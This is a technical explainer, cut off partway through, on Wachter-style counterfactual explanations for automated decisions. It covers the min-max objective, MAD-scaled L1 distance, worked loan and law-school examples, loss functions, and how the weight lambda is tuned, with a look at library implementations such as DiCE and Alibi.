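# Wachter-style counterfactual explanations: the prediction loss, the L1 distance penalty, and the limits of iterative search with many features

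## What a counterfactual explanation is and how the method searches for one

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of how a person's data would have had to differ for a computer model to reach a different decision about her. In the original example, a lender turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and tells her that she would have got the loan if she earned £45,000. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017; also cited as 2018) proposed using such statements to explain automated decisions and gave a method for computing them. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) call counterfactual explanations the standard approach in machine learning for helping people understand decisions about them.

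A counterfactual explanation says that the model gave a particular score because certain variables had particular values. It also says which other values would have led to a different specified score if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the values change as little as possible. The *counterfactual* is the changed input, such as the same applicant with the same job, age and debts but £15,000 more income. The explanation is a sentence listing the differences between the original input and the counterfactual.

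Wachter and colleagues took the idea from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if, were it false, she would not believe it. The paper adapts this condition so that q explains why S believes p if S would stop believing p once q were false. In the loan example, S is the lender's model and q is a statement of the applicant's income. The belief need not be sound. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person who trusts someone for being a Capricorn. Similarly, the loan counterfactual can be true of the lender's model even if income has no bearing on who repays.

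Before counterfactual explanations, machine-learning researchers had mostly explained a decision by fitting a simple model, often a straight line, to the complicated one near the case being explained. Wachter and colleagues use a curve of one variable to show the problem with this approach. In their example, someone wants to lower her score to −10 or below. A line fitted tightly around her current position predicts that an input of −2.5 will achieve this, but the true score there is 91.5. A line fitted over a different range slopes the other way and points to an input near 0.9, which is a local peak. The counterfactual is 2.15, an input that does give her the score she wants. Wachter and colleagues drew the curve to illustrate the problem, and they grant that the counterfactual would not help someone who wanted to know the local slope.

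### What the explanation is for

The paper's three aims are to help the person affected by a decision understand why the model made it, to give her grounds to contest it, and to show her what she could change to get a better result in future.

Understanding is the easiest of these to supply, but a counterfactual supplies it only in part, because it shows only some of the ways the decision depends on the applicant's data. She learns that her income mattered, but not whether her postcode did too.

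A counterfactual can help a loan applicant contest a decision by leading her to an error in her data. If the lender has her income wrong, the counterfactual directs her to that figure, when she might otherwise have to check tens of thousands of records. A counterfactual can also provide direct evidence that a prediction depended on race. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For one black student with a below-average prediction, the search returned a counterfactual that raised the exam score from 28.0 to 33.5 and changed the student's race to white. Wachter and colleagues warn, however, that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

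Huang and Grote take that warning further. They argue that the features a person can usefully contest, such as race or age, tend to be ones she cannot change, so a counterfactual that helps her challenge a past decision seldom helps her get a better one next time. They imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have got the post with one more year of experience and would also have got it had he been white. If the extra year counts as the smaller change, a search for the smallest change reports only the year. A company with something to hide could also choose which counterfactual to disclose. Ruling out discrimination would mean checking combinations of features as well as single ones, because a model might reject a candidate it would accept if she were both white and male, but not if she were only one of these. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of suspect features.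 Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because the distance in the search takes no account of which features a decision-maker may lawfully use.

Advice for changing a future decision can also go out of date before the person manages to follow it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a loan applicant who takes two years to make the changes her counterfactual recommends. With a complicated model, the difference in her age alone may make the advice wrong. The lender may also have replaced the model. Wachter and colleagues partly anticipated this, and suggested that a lender could freeze the model for each applicant or promise by contract to honour the counterfactual for a set period. They also conceded that in life one change brings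 others. A person who raises her income by changing career alters more than her income, but the definition holds everything else constant.

The proposal came out of a dispute over European law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them, and Article 22 gives them a right to contest such decisions. The word "explanation" appears only in a non-binding recital, and Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that there was no binding right to one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that others replied that the rights together required explanation in practice. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since superseded the 2017 position with *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A woman in Austria had been refused a €10-a-month phone contract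 because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the regulation gave her "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result, and that neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would satisfy it. It added that the Austrian court "could" find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not require one or mention the smallest change. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that explanations alone fall short of the right to contest. The regulation may still change. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states agreed a position on amending it in October 2026, and talks with the European Parliament come next.

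### Holding the model fixed and moving the input

The search treats the model as a function f that takes a list of numbers x and returns a single number. Each number in x is a *feature*, something the model takes into account, and d is the number of features. The law student above has d = 3 features: a grade average of 3.3, an exam score of 28.0 and a race coded as 1 for black. For her, f(x) is −0.77, on a scale where 0 is the average student. The *target*, y′, is the output she would like instead, in this case 0. The counterfactual, x′, is another list of three numbers: 3.3, 33.5 and 0. With a lender's model, the output might be a probability of repayment, and the target a probability high enough for the lender to approve the loan.

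A *distance* is a rule that turns the differences between x and x′ into one number, so that a computer can compare a change in exam score with a change in grades and choose the smaller. This rule determines what "smallest change" means in practice, and Wachter and colleagues offered theirs only as a sensible first choice. A *gradient* is a list of slopes, one for each of the d features. The slope for a student's exam score, for example, is the change in the predicted grade divided by a tiny change in the score, with the other features held fixed. The gradient shows which small changes to the input would move the output fastest, and in which direction. *Iterative optimisation* uses the gradient to improve a guess in many small steps, recalculating the gradient at each new position.

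The engineer leaves the trained model unchanged and starts from a trial input x′ filled with random values. An optimiser then adjusts x′ in small steps to reduce a quantity that grows with both the gap between f(x′) and y′ and the distance between x′ and x. It stops when that quantity no longer falls. Without the distance penalty, any input that secured the loan would do, including a millionaire's finances. If the output still misses the target, the engineer gives the gap more weight and runs the optimiser again. The optimiser can also stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest, so Wachter and colleagues ran the search from several random starts and kept the best result. The other end points can serve as alternative explanations.

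The search uses the same optimisation methods as neural network training. Training adjusts the *weights*, the internal numbers that determine what f computes, while the inputs and their correct answers stay fixed, whereas the search keeps the weights fixed and changes the input. Wachter and colleagues found that any optimiser able to train the model seemed to work about equally well for the search, and they used Adam, a common one, throughout.

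The search keeps the model's weights fixed and changes the inputs, so it has one unknown per feature and grows with every feature added. Even the small network for law students has hundreds of weights, but the search over its inputs has only three unknowns. A developer can train a model once and use it for everybody, but each applicant needs a separate search, so a lender with ten thousand refused applicants has to run ten thousand searches.

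### Gradient access and query-only access

The applicant can understand a counterfactual explanation, which shows two incomes and two outcomes, without seeing the model's weights, but the original search for one uses the model's internals. Wachter and colleagues attribute the search's efficiency to the fact that modern models are differentiable, meaning that a computer can calculate their gradients exactly. To do this, the software has to work back through the model's internal operations from output to input. Wachter and colleagues point out that researchers were already running nearly the same computation on very large image classifiers, to find small alterations that make a classifier mislabel a picture. The phrase "without opening the black box" has led to some confusion about what the method needs. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*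 (2025) describes it as working without access to the model's internals, and Huang and Grote present it as independent of the type of model. Both descriptions fit the explanation much better than the original search.

*Gradient access* is the ability to differentiate the model's output with respect to its input. A lender's own engineers have it if the model is a neural network. *Query-only access* is the ability to submit inputs and read the resulting predictions. Outside auditors and customers of someone else's scoring service usually have only this. Even a model's owner may lack gradient access. The output of a decision tree, for example, stays constant as its input varies and then jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gives an optimiser no direction to follow.

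The original paper considers both access to gradients and access to predictions alone, but does not separate them. Its experiments use networks trained for the paper. It also proposes "auditing APIs", online interfaces through which individuals or independent auditors could request counterfactuals from the provider or perhaps compute their own, with the provider keeping a record of the model as it was on the day of the decision. A provider that answers such requests can use gradients internally without revealing them. An auditor whose interface returns only predictions must either search without gradients or estimate them by changing one feature slightly at a time and querying the model again, which takes more queries as the number of features grows.

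## Writing the objective: prediction loss and scaled distance

Wachter and colleagues write the search for the smallest change that reaches the target in one line:

minimise over x′, and maximise over λ, the quantity λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here (f(x′) − y′)² is the *prediction loss*, the squared gap between the model's output and the target; d(x, x′) is the distance; and λ weights the loss.

The inner maximisation finds how large λ can make the total for a fixed trial input x′. If the model gives x′ a score of 0.4 and the target is 0.5, the loss is 0.01. A λ of 100 then adds 1 to the total, a λ of a million adds 10,000, and there is no upper limit. If x′ hits the target exactly, the loss is zero and the total is just the distance, d(x, x′), whatever the value of λ. The inner maximum is therefore d(x, x′) when f(x′) = y′ and infinite otherwise, so the outer minimisation finds the smallest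 distance among the inputs that reach the target. If no input reaches it, every total is infinite and the formula has no solution. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019), a sequel by one of the original paper's three authors, states the problem in this constrained form from the start.

Because a computer cannot work with an infinite λ, the engineer raises λ from one run to the next until the output is close enough to the target. In *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations*, Mc Grath, Costabello and colleagues (2018) set a tolerance ε and accept x′ once the gap between output and target is no larger than ε. Russell notes that as λ grows, the answer approaches either the closest input that reaches the target or a local minimum of the squared gap.

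Some later work, such as *Counterfactual Training* (2026), multiplies the distance by λ. A larger λ then keeps the counterfactual closer to the original, the reverse of its effect in the 2017 formula.

### Measuring a change in MADs

The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes over all features. Without scaling, it depends on the units. A £12,000 rise in income adds 12,000 to the total, while ten extra missed payments add 10. Wachter and colleagues therefore divide each change by the feature's *median absolute deviation* (MAD), which is how far a typical person's value lies from the median.

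Suppose seven past applicants earn £18,000, £22,000, £26,000, £30,000, £34,000, £42,000 and £95,000. The median is £30,000. Sorted from smallest to largest, their distances from the median are 0, 4, 4, 8, 12, 12 and 65 thousand pounds. The MAD is the middle distance, £8,000. The standard deviation is about £24,300, mostly because of the one high earner. If she earned £50,000 instead, the standard deviation would fall to about £10,400 and the MAD would stay the same.

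In symbols, for feature k,

MADₖ = median over people j of |Xⱼₖ − median of column k|

d(x, x′) = sum over features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Suppose the same seven people have savings of £0, £1,000, £3,000, £4,000, £5,000, £6,000 and £20,000. The median is £4,000 and the MAD is £2,000. A counterfactual that raises one applicant's income by £12,000 and her savings by £1,000 has a scaled distance of 12/8 + 1/2 = 2. The raw L1 distance would be 13,000, nearly all of it from income.

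Some versions of SciPy, a Python library for numerical work, have a function that multiplies the MAD by 1.4826 by default to match the standard deviation for bell-shaped data. For the income column, this function would return about £11,900. If every feature has the same factor, the ranking of counterfactuals doesn't change and adjusting λ compensates for the factor, but the factor matters when some features use a different divisor.

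The MAD measures how much a feature varies in the data, not how hard the feature is to change. DiCE, a widely used library for counterfactual explanations, divides by the MAD by default. DiCE's *Advanced options to customize Counterfactual Explanations* gives an example with census data, where the resulting weights penalize a change in age about seven times as heavily as a change of category, and a change in weekly hours about three times as heavily as a change in age. The guide acknowledges that this "may sound odd", since people can't change their age. Age has a lower weight than hours because ages vary more in the data. When the guide uses equal weights instead, most of the counterfactuals push age and hours to the ends of their ranges, which are 17 to 90 years and 1 to 99 hours. The scaling is therefore useful, even though its weights don't show what a person could change.

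The division fails when a feature's MAD is zero, which happens whenever more than half of the people share one value. For example, if seven people have 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 5 missed payments, the median is 0, and so is the median distance from it. Any change to the feature then adds an infinite amount to the distance, and leaving it unchanged gives 0/0, which software records as "not a number" and carries into the total. Russell points out that yes-or-no features have a MAD of zero whatever the split, except possibly when it is exactly half and half.

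For such features, Russell uses the standard deviation, multiplied by a constant that makes it comparable to a MAD. The constant he names is Φ⁻¹(3/4), the point below which three quarters of a standard bell curve lies. Its value is 0.6745, but the paper mistakenly prints the reciprocal, 1.48. Russell reports that 6% of the people in the law-school data are black, so the race column has a standard deviation of about 0.24. With 0.6745, a change of race adds 6.2 units to the distance, as much as moving another feature by 6.2 MADs. With 1.48, it adds 2.8. For the missed payments above, the correct constant gives a divisor of about 1.16, so each payment adds 0.86 units.

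When a MAD is zero or less, DiCE instead substitutes a number described in its documentation only as "a practical value". For a mostly constant numerical column, the scaled standard deviation seems better because it still reflects the data. If a column never varies, its standard deviation is also zero, and the engineer should hold the feature fixed because the model could not have learned its effect. Columns in Russell's credit data mix real quantities with codes such as −9 for "no bureau record", so he discards the coded entries before computing the MAD.

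### Why the L1 distance leads to few changes

The sum of absolute changes has an advantage over the more familiar straight-line distance, or L2, because it tends to leave most features unchanged. A score that is linear in two features is enough to show why.

Suppose a lender's score rises by 0.4 for each MAD of extra income (£8,000) and by 0.2 for each MAD of extra savings (£2,000). An applicant needs 0.6 more to get the loan. If her income changes by a MADs and her savings by b MADs, then 0.4a + 0.2b must equal 0.6. The search minimises |a| + |b| under L1 and a² + b² under squared L2.

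| Change | L1 distance | Squared L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income +£12,000 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Savings +£6,000 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Income +£9,600 and savings +£1,200 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The first row has the smallest L1 distance and the third has the smallest squared L2 distance. Under L1, each MAD of change adds 1 to the distance, however far the feature has already moved. Raising the score by one point adds 1/0.4 = 2.5 if only income changes and 1/0.2 = 5 if only savings change, so the L1 solution leaves savings alone. Under squared L2, the first small change to a feature adds almost nothing and each further one adds more. Moving savings by a tenth of a MAD adds 0.01, against 0.1 under L1. The squared L2 distance is therefore smallest when the change is spread so that the next small gain in score would add the same distance through either feature, which happens at a = 1.2 and b = 0.6. With a linear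 score and any number of features, L1 puts the whole change on the feature with the largest effect per MAD, while squared L2 changes every feature that has an effect, in proportion to that effect.

The L1 penalty does not always confine the change to one feature. If two features have equal effects on the score per MAD, reaching the target by changing either one or any mixture of the two gives the same L1 distance. If the applicant's income cannot rise by more than £8,000, the rest of the change has to come from savings. With a curved model, changing the first feature may stop helping before the score reaches the target.

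In practice, counterfactuals can change more features than the argument predicts. Mc Grath and colleagues generated counterfactuals with the MAD-scaled L1 distance for 5,000 home-credit applications with 22 features. On average, a counterfactual changed 1.5 features for a gradient-boosting model, 2.5 for a linear support vector machine, 4.86 for logistic regression and 8.88 for a small neural network. The support vector machine and logistic regression have linear scores, so changing one feature should have been enough unless it reached a limit. The paper does not explain the excess. One likely cause is the optimiser, Nelder–Mead, which uses only the model's predictions. It starts from a random input and has to bring every unneeded feature back to exactly its original value, so it may stop close to the sparse solution that L1 favours without reaching it.

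Mc Grath and colleagues also weighted each feature's term in the distance separately, to encourage changes to the features that best separate good applications from bad. The average fell from 4.86 to 3.95 for logistic regression, but only from 8.88 to 8.34 for the neural network. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) includes a variant that replaces L1 with the elastic net, a blend of L1 and squared L2.

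If the goal is to change few features, one could count the changes directly. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) study this measure, known as the Hamming distance, in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*. In the loan example, £12,000 more income, £6,000 more savings and even a million pounds more income would all be equally close, since each changes one feature. Ties are common, so the explanation becomes a list joined by "or". Ignatiev and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs yes if features 1 and 2 are both on or if feature 3 is on. For an input with only feature 1 on, the closest-world explanation is "feature 2 or feature 3". Listing every tied answer can take a lot of computation or, with continuous features, be impossible. A count also jumps from 0 to 1 at the slightest change and is flat after that, so it can't guide a gradient-based search.

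*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) defines the counterfactual more narrowly, as the smallest change to a single feature that flips the decision. For the linear lender, with features measured in MADs, this gives the same result as minimizing L1 distance. But it gives no counterfactual for an applicant whose decision can't be flipped by changing one feature. L1 works in both cases and is differentiable except where a feature equals its original value, which is a good part of why it is still used.

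### Five law students under three distances

Wachter and colleagues tested the choice of distance on their law-school network, which has two hidden layers of 20 units each. They report 941 weights, which matches three hidden layers of that size, whereas two would give 521. The target was the average score for every student, so for the two students already above it, the search looks for changes that lower their score.

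The first distance was unscaled squared L2. The second was squared L2 with each squared change divided by the feature's standard deviation, and the third was L1 with each absolute change divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD). Race is coded as 1 for black students and 0 otherwise, but the search at first treated it as an ordinary number. Each cell gives the earlier grade average (GPA), exam score and race.

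| Student (predicted score) | Original | Squared L2 | Squared L2, scaled | L1, scaled by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.17) | 3.1, 39.0, 0 | 3.0, 39.0, 0.3 | 3.0, 37.0, 0.2 | 3.1, 35.0, 0.1 |
| 2 (0.54) | 3.7, 48.0, 0 | 3.5, 47.9, 0.9 | 3.5, 39.5, 0.4 | 3.7, 33.5, 0.0 |
| 3 (−0.77) | 3.3, 28.0, 1 | 3.5, 28.1, −0.3 | 3.5, 39.8, 0.4 | 3.3, 34.4, 0.1 |
| 4 (−0.83) | 2.4, 28.5, 1 | 2.6, 28.6, −0.4 | 2.7, 37.4, 0.2 | 2.4, 39.3, 0.2 |
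| 5 (−0.57) | 2.7, 18.3, 0 | 2.9, 18.4, −1.0 | 2.8, 28.1, −0.4 | 2.7, 35.8, 0.1 |

Under plain squared L2, the exam score hardly moves, because a change of one exam point is penalized as much as a change of one grade point but changes the prediction far less. Most of the change in the prediction comes from changing race, which takes values that describe nobody (0.9, −0.4, −1.0). Limiting race to the range from 0 to 1 would have removed the negative values but not the fractions.

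Wachter and colleagues instead ran the search twice for each student, once with race held at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer result, which they called the "hybrid" counterfactual. Each additional feature treated this way multiplies the number of runs. Race came out as 0 for all five students under all three distances, so the table below gives only GPA and exam score.

| Student | Squared L2, hybrid | Squared L2 scaled, hybrid | L1 scaled by MAD, hybrid |
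|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5, 38.4 | 3.0, 34.0 | 3.1, 34.0 |
| 2 | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| 3 | 5.3, 28.9 | 3.4, 33.4 | 3.3, 33.5 |
| 4 | 4.8, 29.4 | 2.6, 35.7 | 2.4, 35.8 |
| 5 | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.9, 34.1 | 2.7, 34.9 |

Clamping race removed one absurd result, but plain squared L2 then gives student 2 a GPA of −1.6 and student 5 a GPA of 8.4. Scaling the distance removes these impossible values. The scaled versions of squared L2 and L1 agree to within a point on every exam score, but squared L2 also changes each GPA by 0.1 or 0.2, while L1 leaves all five unchanged. The L1 counterfactuals are more useful to a student because they change only the exam score, as in "if your exam score had been 34.9."

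The tables cover only five students and one network, so they are an illustration and do not show how often L1 produces shorter explanations. The middle column is also not quite the standard rescaling. It divides a squared change by the standard deviation instead of the variance, so the units do not cancel. Recording grades in hundredths of a point would make the GPA term a hundred times as large. The MAD-scaled L1 distance does not depend on the units.

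Russell later put the same five students through a logistic regression and an exact solver. His closest counterfactuals have exam scores of 33.9, 32.3, 31.6, 38.8 and 36.4, with a change of race for students 3 and 4 as before. Because the model is different, these scores can't be used to check the originals. The alternatives he lists for student 1, who is not black, are more telling. Either a GPA of 2.5 or being black, with nothing else changed, would take him below average, whereas the original search reported only a lower exam score for him. Russell argues that the distance penalized changes of race heavily because so few people in the data are black, and that with a slightly less biased model the 2017 method might never have revealed the bias. Dividing by spread is therefore not neutral, because changing membership of a small minority adds a large distance, and explanations tend to leave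 out such changes.

### Diabetes risk with eight features

For a harder case, Wachter and colleagues trained a similar network to predict diabetes risk among women of Pima heritage from eight features, including number of pregnancies, age and body mass index. The network outputs a risk between 0 and 1, and they searched for changes to a woman's features that would make her predicted risk 0.5. They used the MAD-scaled L1 distance and kept every feature within its range in the training data.

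The paper gives results for three women. The first would have a score of 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin level were 154.3, and the second if hers were 169.5. The third would need a plasma glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. In each case six or seven of the eight features are unchanged, which is the sparsity the L1 penalty should produce.

The sentences leave out the women's original values and scores, which a usable explanation would include, so a reader cannot tell whether the insulin level should go up or down, or by how much. A score of 0.51 crosses the halfway mark for a woman who started at 0.3, but not for one who started at 0.8. A clinic that treated every score above 0.5 as high risk would still put the second woman in that group. The squared loss does not distinguish these cases because it depends only on how far the score is from the target, not on which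 side it falls.

### Choosing the target and the loss

Squared error works well when the person wants a particular number, such as an average grade or a given interest rate, because it penalizes overshooting as well as undershooting. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes squared error as the common choice for continuous outputs and cross-entropy for yes-or-no outputs.

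For a decision, by contrast, the applicant only needs to get past the cut-off. Many classifiers compute a raw score s, the *logit*, and turn it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so s = 0 corresponds to p = 0.5. Here we treat the linear lender's score as a logit and start the applicant at s = −0.6, a probability of 0.35. The table shows how much extra income she needs to reach different targets if her savings stay the same.

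| Target probability | Raw score needed | Extra income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | £12,000 |
| 0.73 | 1 | £32,000 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | about £56,000 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | about £104,000 |

Slack and colleagues write the objective with a target of 1, as (f(x′) − 1)². A probability computed from a finite score never equals 1, so under the strict min-max formula every input has an infinite total and there is no solution. In practice the engineer stops early, and the advice the applicant gets depends on when that happens. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), who introduced DiCE in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, object that such targets encourage larger changes than the decision requires.

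Mc Grath and colleagues set the target at 0.5 when explaining approvals. The same objective then shows how far a successful applicant's finances could worsen before the lender would refuse her. A target on the boundary gives the smallest change, but when explaining a rejection, a search that stops slightly short returns an input the model still rejects. Setting the target slightly beyond the lender's actual cut-off, which need not be 0.5, avoids this with little increase in the size of the change.

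Mothilal and colleagues chose the *hinge loss*, which is max(0, 1 − z·s), where z is 1 if the applicant wants a yes and −1 if she wants a no. For a yes, the loss falls steadily as s rises and reaches zero at s = 1, a probability of 0.73, so raising s further doesn't reduce it. They report that the hinge loss never pushed incomes in their loan data to the maximum, although other losses, such as the absolute gap |y′ − f(x′)|, had done so. They give no figures for this comparison, but one would expect the result from the formulas. The margin of 1 is a convention, and an engineer can make it smaller. With a margin of 1, the applicant in the table would need £32,000, when £12,000 would be enough for a yes.

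The hinge loss should be computed from the model's raw score. *GradCFA* (2026), which offers hinge and cross-entropy as alternatives, writes the hinge loss as max(0, 1 − y·f(x′)), with f(x′) as the predicted outcome. If f(x′) is a probability, the loss for a desired positive prediction reaches zero only when that probability is 1, and the hinge loss no longer has its advantage over squared error.

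Cross-entropy for a desired yes is −log p. Like squared error with a target of 1, it can still be reduced after the decision has flipped, though by less and less, because it never reaches zero. Its advantage over squared error is a steeper slope when p is low. For an applicant at p = 0.01, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the raw score has a size of 0.99. The slope of the squared error is only about 0.02, because the curve that turns scores into probabilities is nearly flat there. With a slope that small, the distance penalty can keep the search at the original input. The hinge loss is also steep at that point, with a slope of 1. *Counterfactual Training* uses cross-entropy computed from the raw scores, together with an L1 penalty.

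*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) lists an even simpler option, the zero-one loss, which is 1 until the model gives the desired decision and 0 once it does. This loss matches the applicant's goal exactly, but its gradient is zero everywhere except at the decision boundary, where it is undefined, so it is useful only for methods that do not rely on gradients.

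Categorical features are another reason to prefer a one-sided loss for decisions. Russell requires the score to be on the right side of the boundary, not exactly on it, because switching a category can carry an input past the boundary. Suppose moving from renting to owning raises an applicant's score from −0.6 to 0.3. Squared error with a target of 0 counts the extra 0.3 as a miss, and with a large λ the search will worsen another feature, perhaps by lowering her income, to bring the score back to 0. The hinge loss avoids this because it doesn't penalize a score for overshooting the target.

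## Setting the weight between reaching the target and staying close

Any finite λ leaves the counterfactual a little short of the target, because closing the last of the gap would reduce the weighted loss by less than it would increase the distance penalty. This shortfall is easy to calculate for a linear score.

### The threshold and the shortfall

Suppose the score is linear in features measured in MADs. Let m be the largest effect per MAD of any feature, and g the gap between the applicant's score and the target. The L1 distance puts the whole change on the feature with the largest effect, so the search has only one number to choose: a, the number of MADs by which that feature moves. The total is

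λ(g − ma)² + a

As a grows, the first term falls at a rate of 2λm(g − ma) and the second rises at a rate of 1. At the start, where a = 0, the loss falls faster than the distance rises only if 2λmg is more than 1. So nothing moves until

λ > 1/(2mg)

Above that threshold, a grows until the two rates are equal. The gap that remains at that point is

g − ma = 1/(2λm)

In the loan example m is 0.4 and g is 0.6, which puts the threshold at about 2.08.

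| λ | Extra income | Score still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | £0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | £7,000 | 0.25 |
| 25 | £11,000 | 0.05 |
| 50 | £11,500 | 0.025 |
| no limit | £12,000 | 0 |

Doubling λ halves the shortfall but never removes it. With the target set 0.1 above the lender's cut-off and λ = 25, the search returns a counterfactual in which her income is £13,000 higher and her score is 0.05 above the cut-off.

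The threshold rises as the gap shrinks. A second applicant who is 0.2 short has a threshold of 6.25. At λ = 5, the search returns a £7,000 rise for the applicant who is 0.6 short but leaves the second applicant's data unchanged, although she is much closer to getting the loan.

The shortfall also helps to infer whether the original scores, which are missing from the three diabetes examples, were above or below the target. A converged search normally stops on the side of the target it started from, so a result of 0.51 against a target of 0.5 suggests that all three women started above 0.5 and that the changes lower their predicted risk. This is uncertain because an optimiser that stopped early could have ended on either side.

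The threshold comes from the L1 distance. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021) solves the same problem for a linear score and squared L2 distance, with λ multiplying the distance. With λ back on the loss, a starting gap g shrinks to g/(1 + λ‖w‖²), where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared effects, or 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.2 for the loan. The gap of 0.6 shrinks to 0.5 at λ = 1 and to 0.3 at λ = 5. Any λ above zero produces some change, and at a given λ every applicant closes the same fraction of her gap. The paper's proof drops a factor of 1/λ near the end and so gives a finite "optimal" λ that would hit the target exactly, but in the paper's notation only λ = 0 closes the gap.

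### Why confident predictions are harder to move

When the output is a probability, the threshold also depends on how confident the model is. If f is the probability the model gives the applicant, its slope with respect to the raw score is f(1 − f), which is 0.24 at f = 0.4 and only 0.001 at f = 0.001. With squared error and a target of 1, the search leaves the applicant's own data only if

2λ × 0.4 × f(1 − f)² > 1

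At f = 0.4 this takes a λ of about 9, and at f = 0.001 a λ of about 1,250. A target of 0.5 requires a larger λ still. For the applicant at 0.001 it is about 2,500, because the gap in the loss is half as large.

With cross-entropy, whose slope stays steep when f is low, the condition is only λ × 0.4 × (1 − f) > 1. A logarithm alone does not guarantee a steep slope. Some methods lower the log-probability of the model's original decision instead of raising that of the decision the person wants. With two classes, the slope of that loss is f, which is nearly zero when the model assigns a high probability to refusal. The table gives the λ needed to leave the starting point under each loss, again with an effect of 0.4.

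| Starting probability | Squared error, target 1 | Cross-entropy for the desired decision | Log-probability of the original decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8.7 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 2.8 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 2.5 | 250 |
| 0.001 | 1,250 | 2.5 | 2,500 |

Veglianti, Antonelli and Tolomei (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Hypergraph Neural Networks*, ran into this with the loss in the last column. Their models classify items in a network whose links can each join many items, and a counterfactual deletes some of an item's links. They found that over-confident predictions gave a flat loss and were harder to change. On a co-authorship dataset, 200 steps changed the prediction for 10% of items at a learning rate of 1, for 32% at a rate of 10 and for 54% at a rate of 100. (The *learning rate* sets the size of each step.)

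To address this, they computed the learning rate from the gradient. A small step lowers the loss by roughly the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. They divided the fall in log-probability needed to change the decision by the number of steps left, then chose the learning rate that should produce that much progress per step. This makes the steps larger where the loss is flatter. Recomputing the rate at every step changed 96% of predictions on the same dataset, and recomputing it only at steps whose number was a power of two changed 99%.

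With squared error, a larger λ can get a stalled search moving, but it can also send the search too far. For the applicant at 0.001, with a target of 1, a λ of 1,300 is just enough to start the search. As her probability rises, the slope steepens, and the search continues until she reaches about 0.97. That takes about £207,000 of extra income, when £138,000 would have brought her to 0.5. The minimum far from her data is already the lower of the two at a λ of about 22, but a search that starts from her own data cannot reach it until λ is about 1,250. The random starts that Wachter and colleagues use against local minima also help here, because some of them begin beyond the flat region.

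### Raising λ step by step

Wachter and colleagues raise λ after each run until the output is close enough to the target, but they leave the starting λ, the size of each increase and the tolerance ε to the engineer. Larger increases take fewer runs but add to the change the applicant has to make. For the linear loan with ε = 0.05, the smallest change within the tolerance is £11,000, at λ = 25. Starting at λ = 1 and doubling each time takes six runs. The first two, at λ = 1 and λ = 2, are below the threshold and return the applicant's data unchanged, and the sixth, at λ = 32, gives a change of £11,219. Multiplying by ten each time takes three runs but ends at λ = 100, which gives a change of £11,750.

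Russell explains that starting with a very large λ to avoid this work makes the optimisation unstable. The objective becomes a deep, narrow valley along the decision boundary. The sparse solutions that L1 favours also lie at corners of the objective, where the gradient jumps.

The loan example shows how slowly a search can move along the valley. Suppose plain gradient descent has reached the target by raising only savings, by 3 MADs. To reach the better answer, which raises only income, by 1.5 MADs, it has to exchange savings for income along the boundary. The loss is so steep across the valley that any learning rate above 1/(λ‖w‖²) makes the search bounce from side to side with growing swings. Only the distance penalty moves the search along the valley. Raising λ from 50 to 50,000 lowers the largest stable learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 and lengthens the exchange from about 75 steps to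 about 75,000. These numbers would differ for Adam, which adjusts the step size for each feature separately, but Adam also has to follow the valley.

This is a good reason to start with a small λ and begin each later run from the previous result. With a small λ, the valley of low loss is wide, and the search can settle on the right features before a larger λ narrows it. Some random starts are still useful when the model's prediction is confident, because the previous result may be the unchanged input.

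### Alibi's sweep and bisection

Alibi, an open-source library from Seldon, chooses the weight automatically. Seldon's *Counterfactual Instances* gives the objective as the squared gap between the model's probability for the desired class and a target probability, plus λ times the L1 distance. In the original formula, λ multiplies the prediction loss instead, so a λ of 0.1 in Alibi corresponds to 10 there, and a smaller λ in Alibi gives more weight to reaching the target.

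The documentation keeps the words "min" and "max" from the 2017 formula. Taken literally, with λ on the distance, maximising over λ would make every total infinite except that of the unchanged input. The procedure it goes on to describe is sensible:

1. Sweep λ over a wide range, for example from 10⁻¹ down to 10⁻¹⁰, and note where the search finds inputs within the tolerance.
2. Take a value that works and a larger one that does not as the lower and upper bounds.
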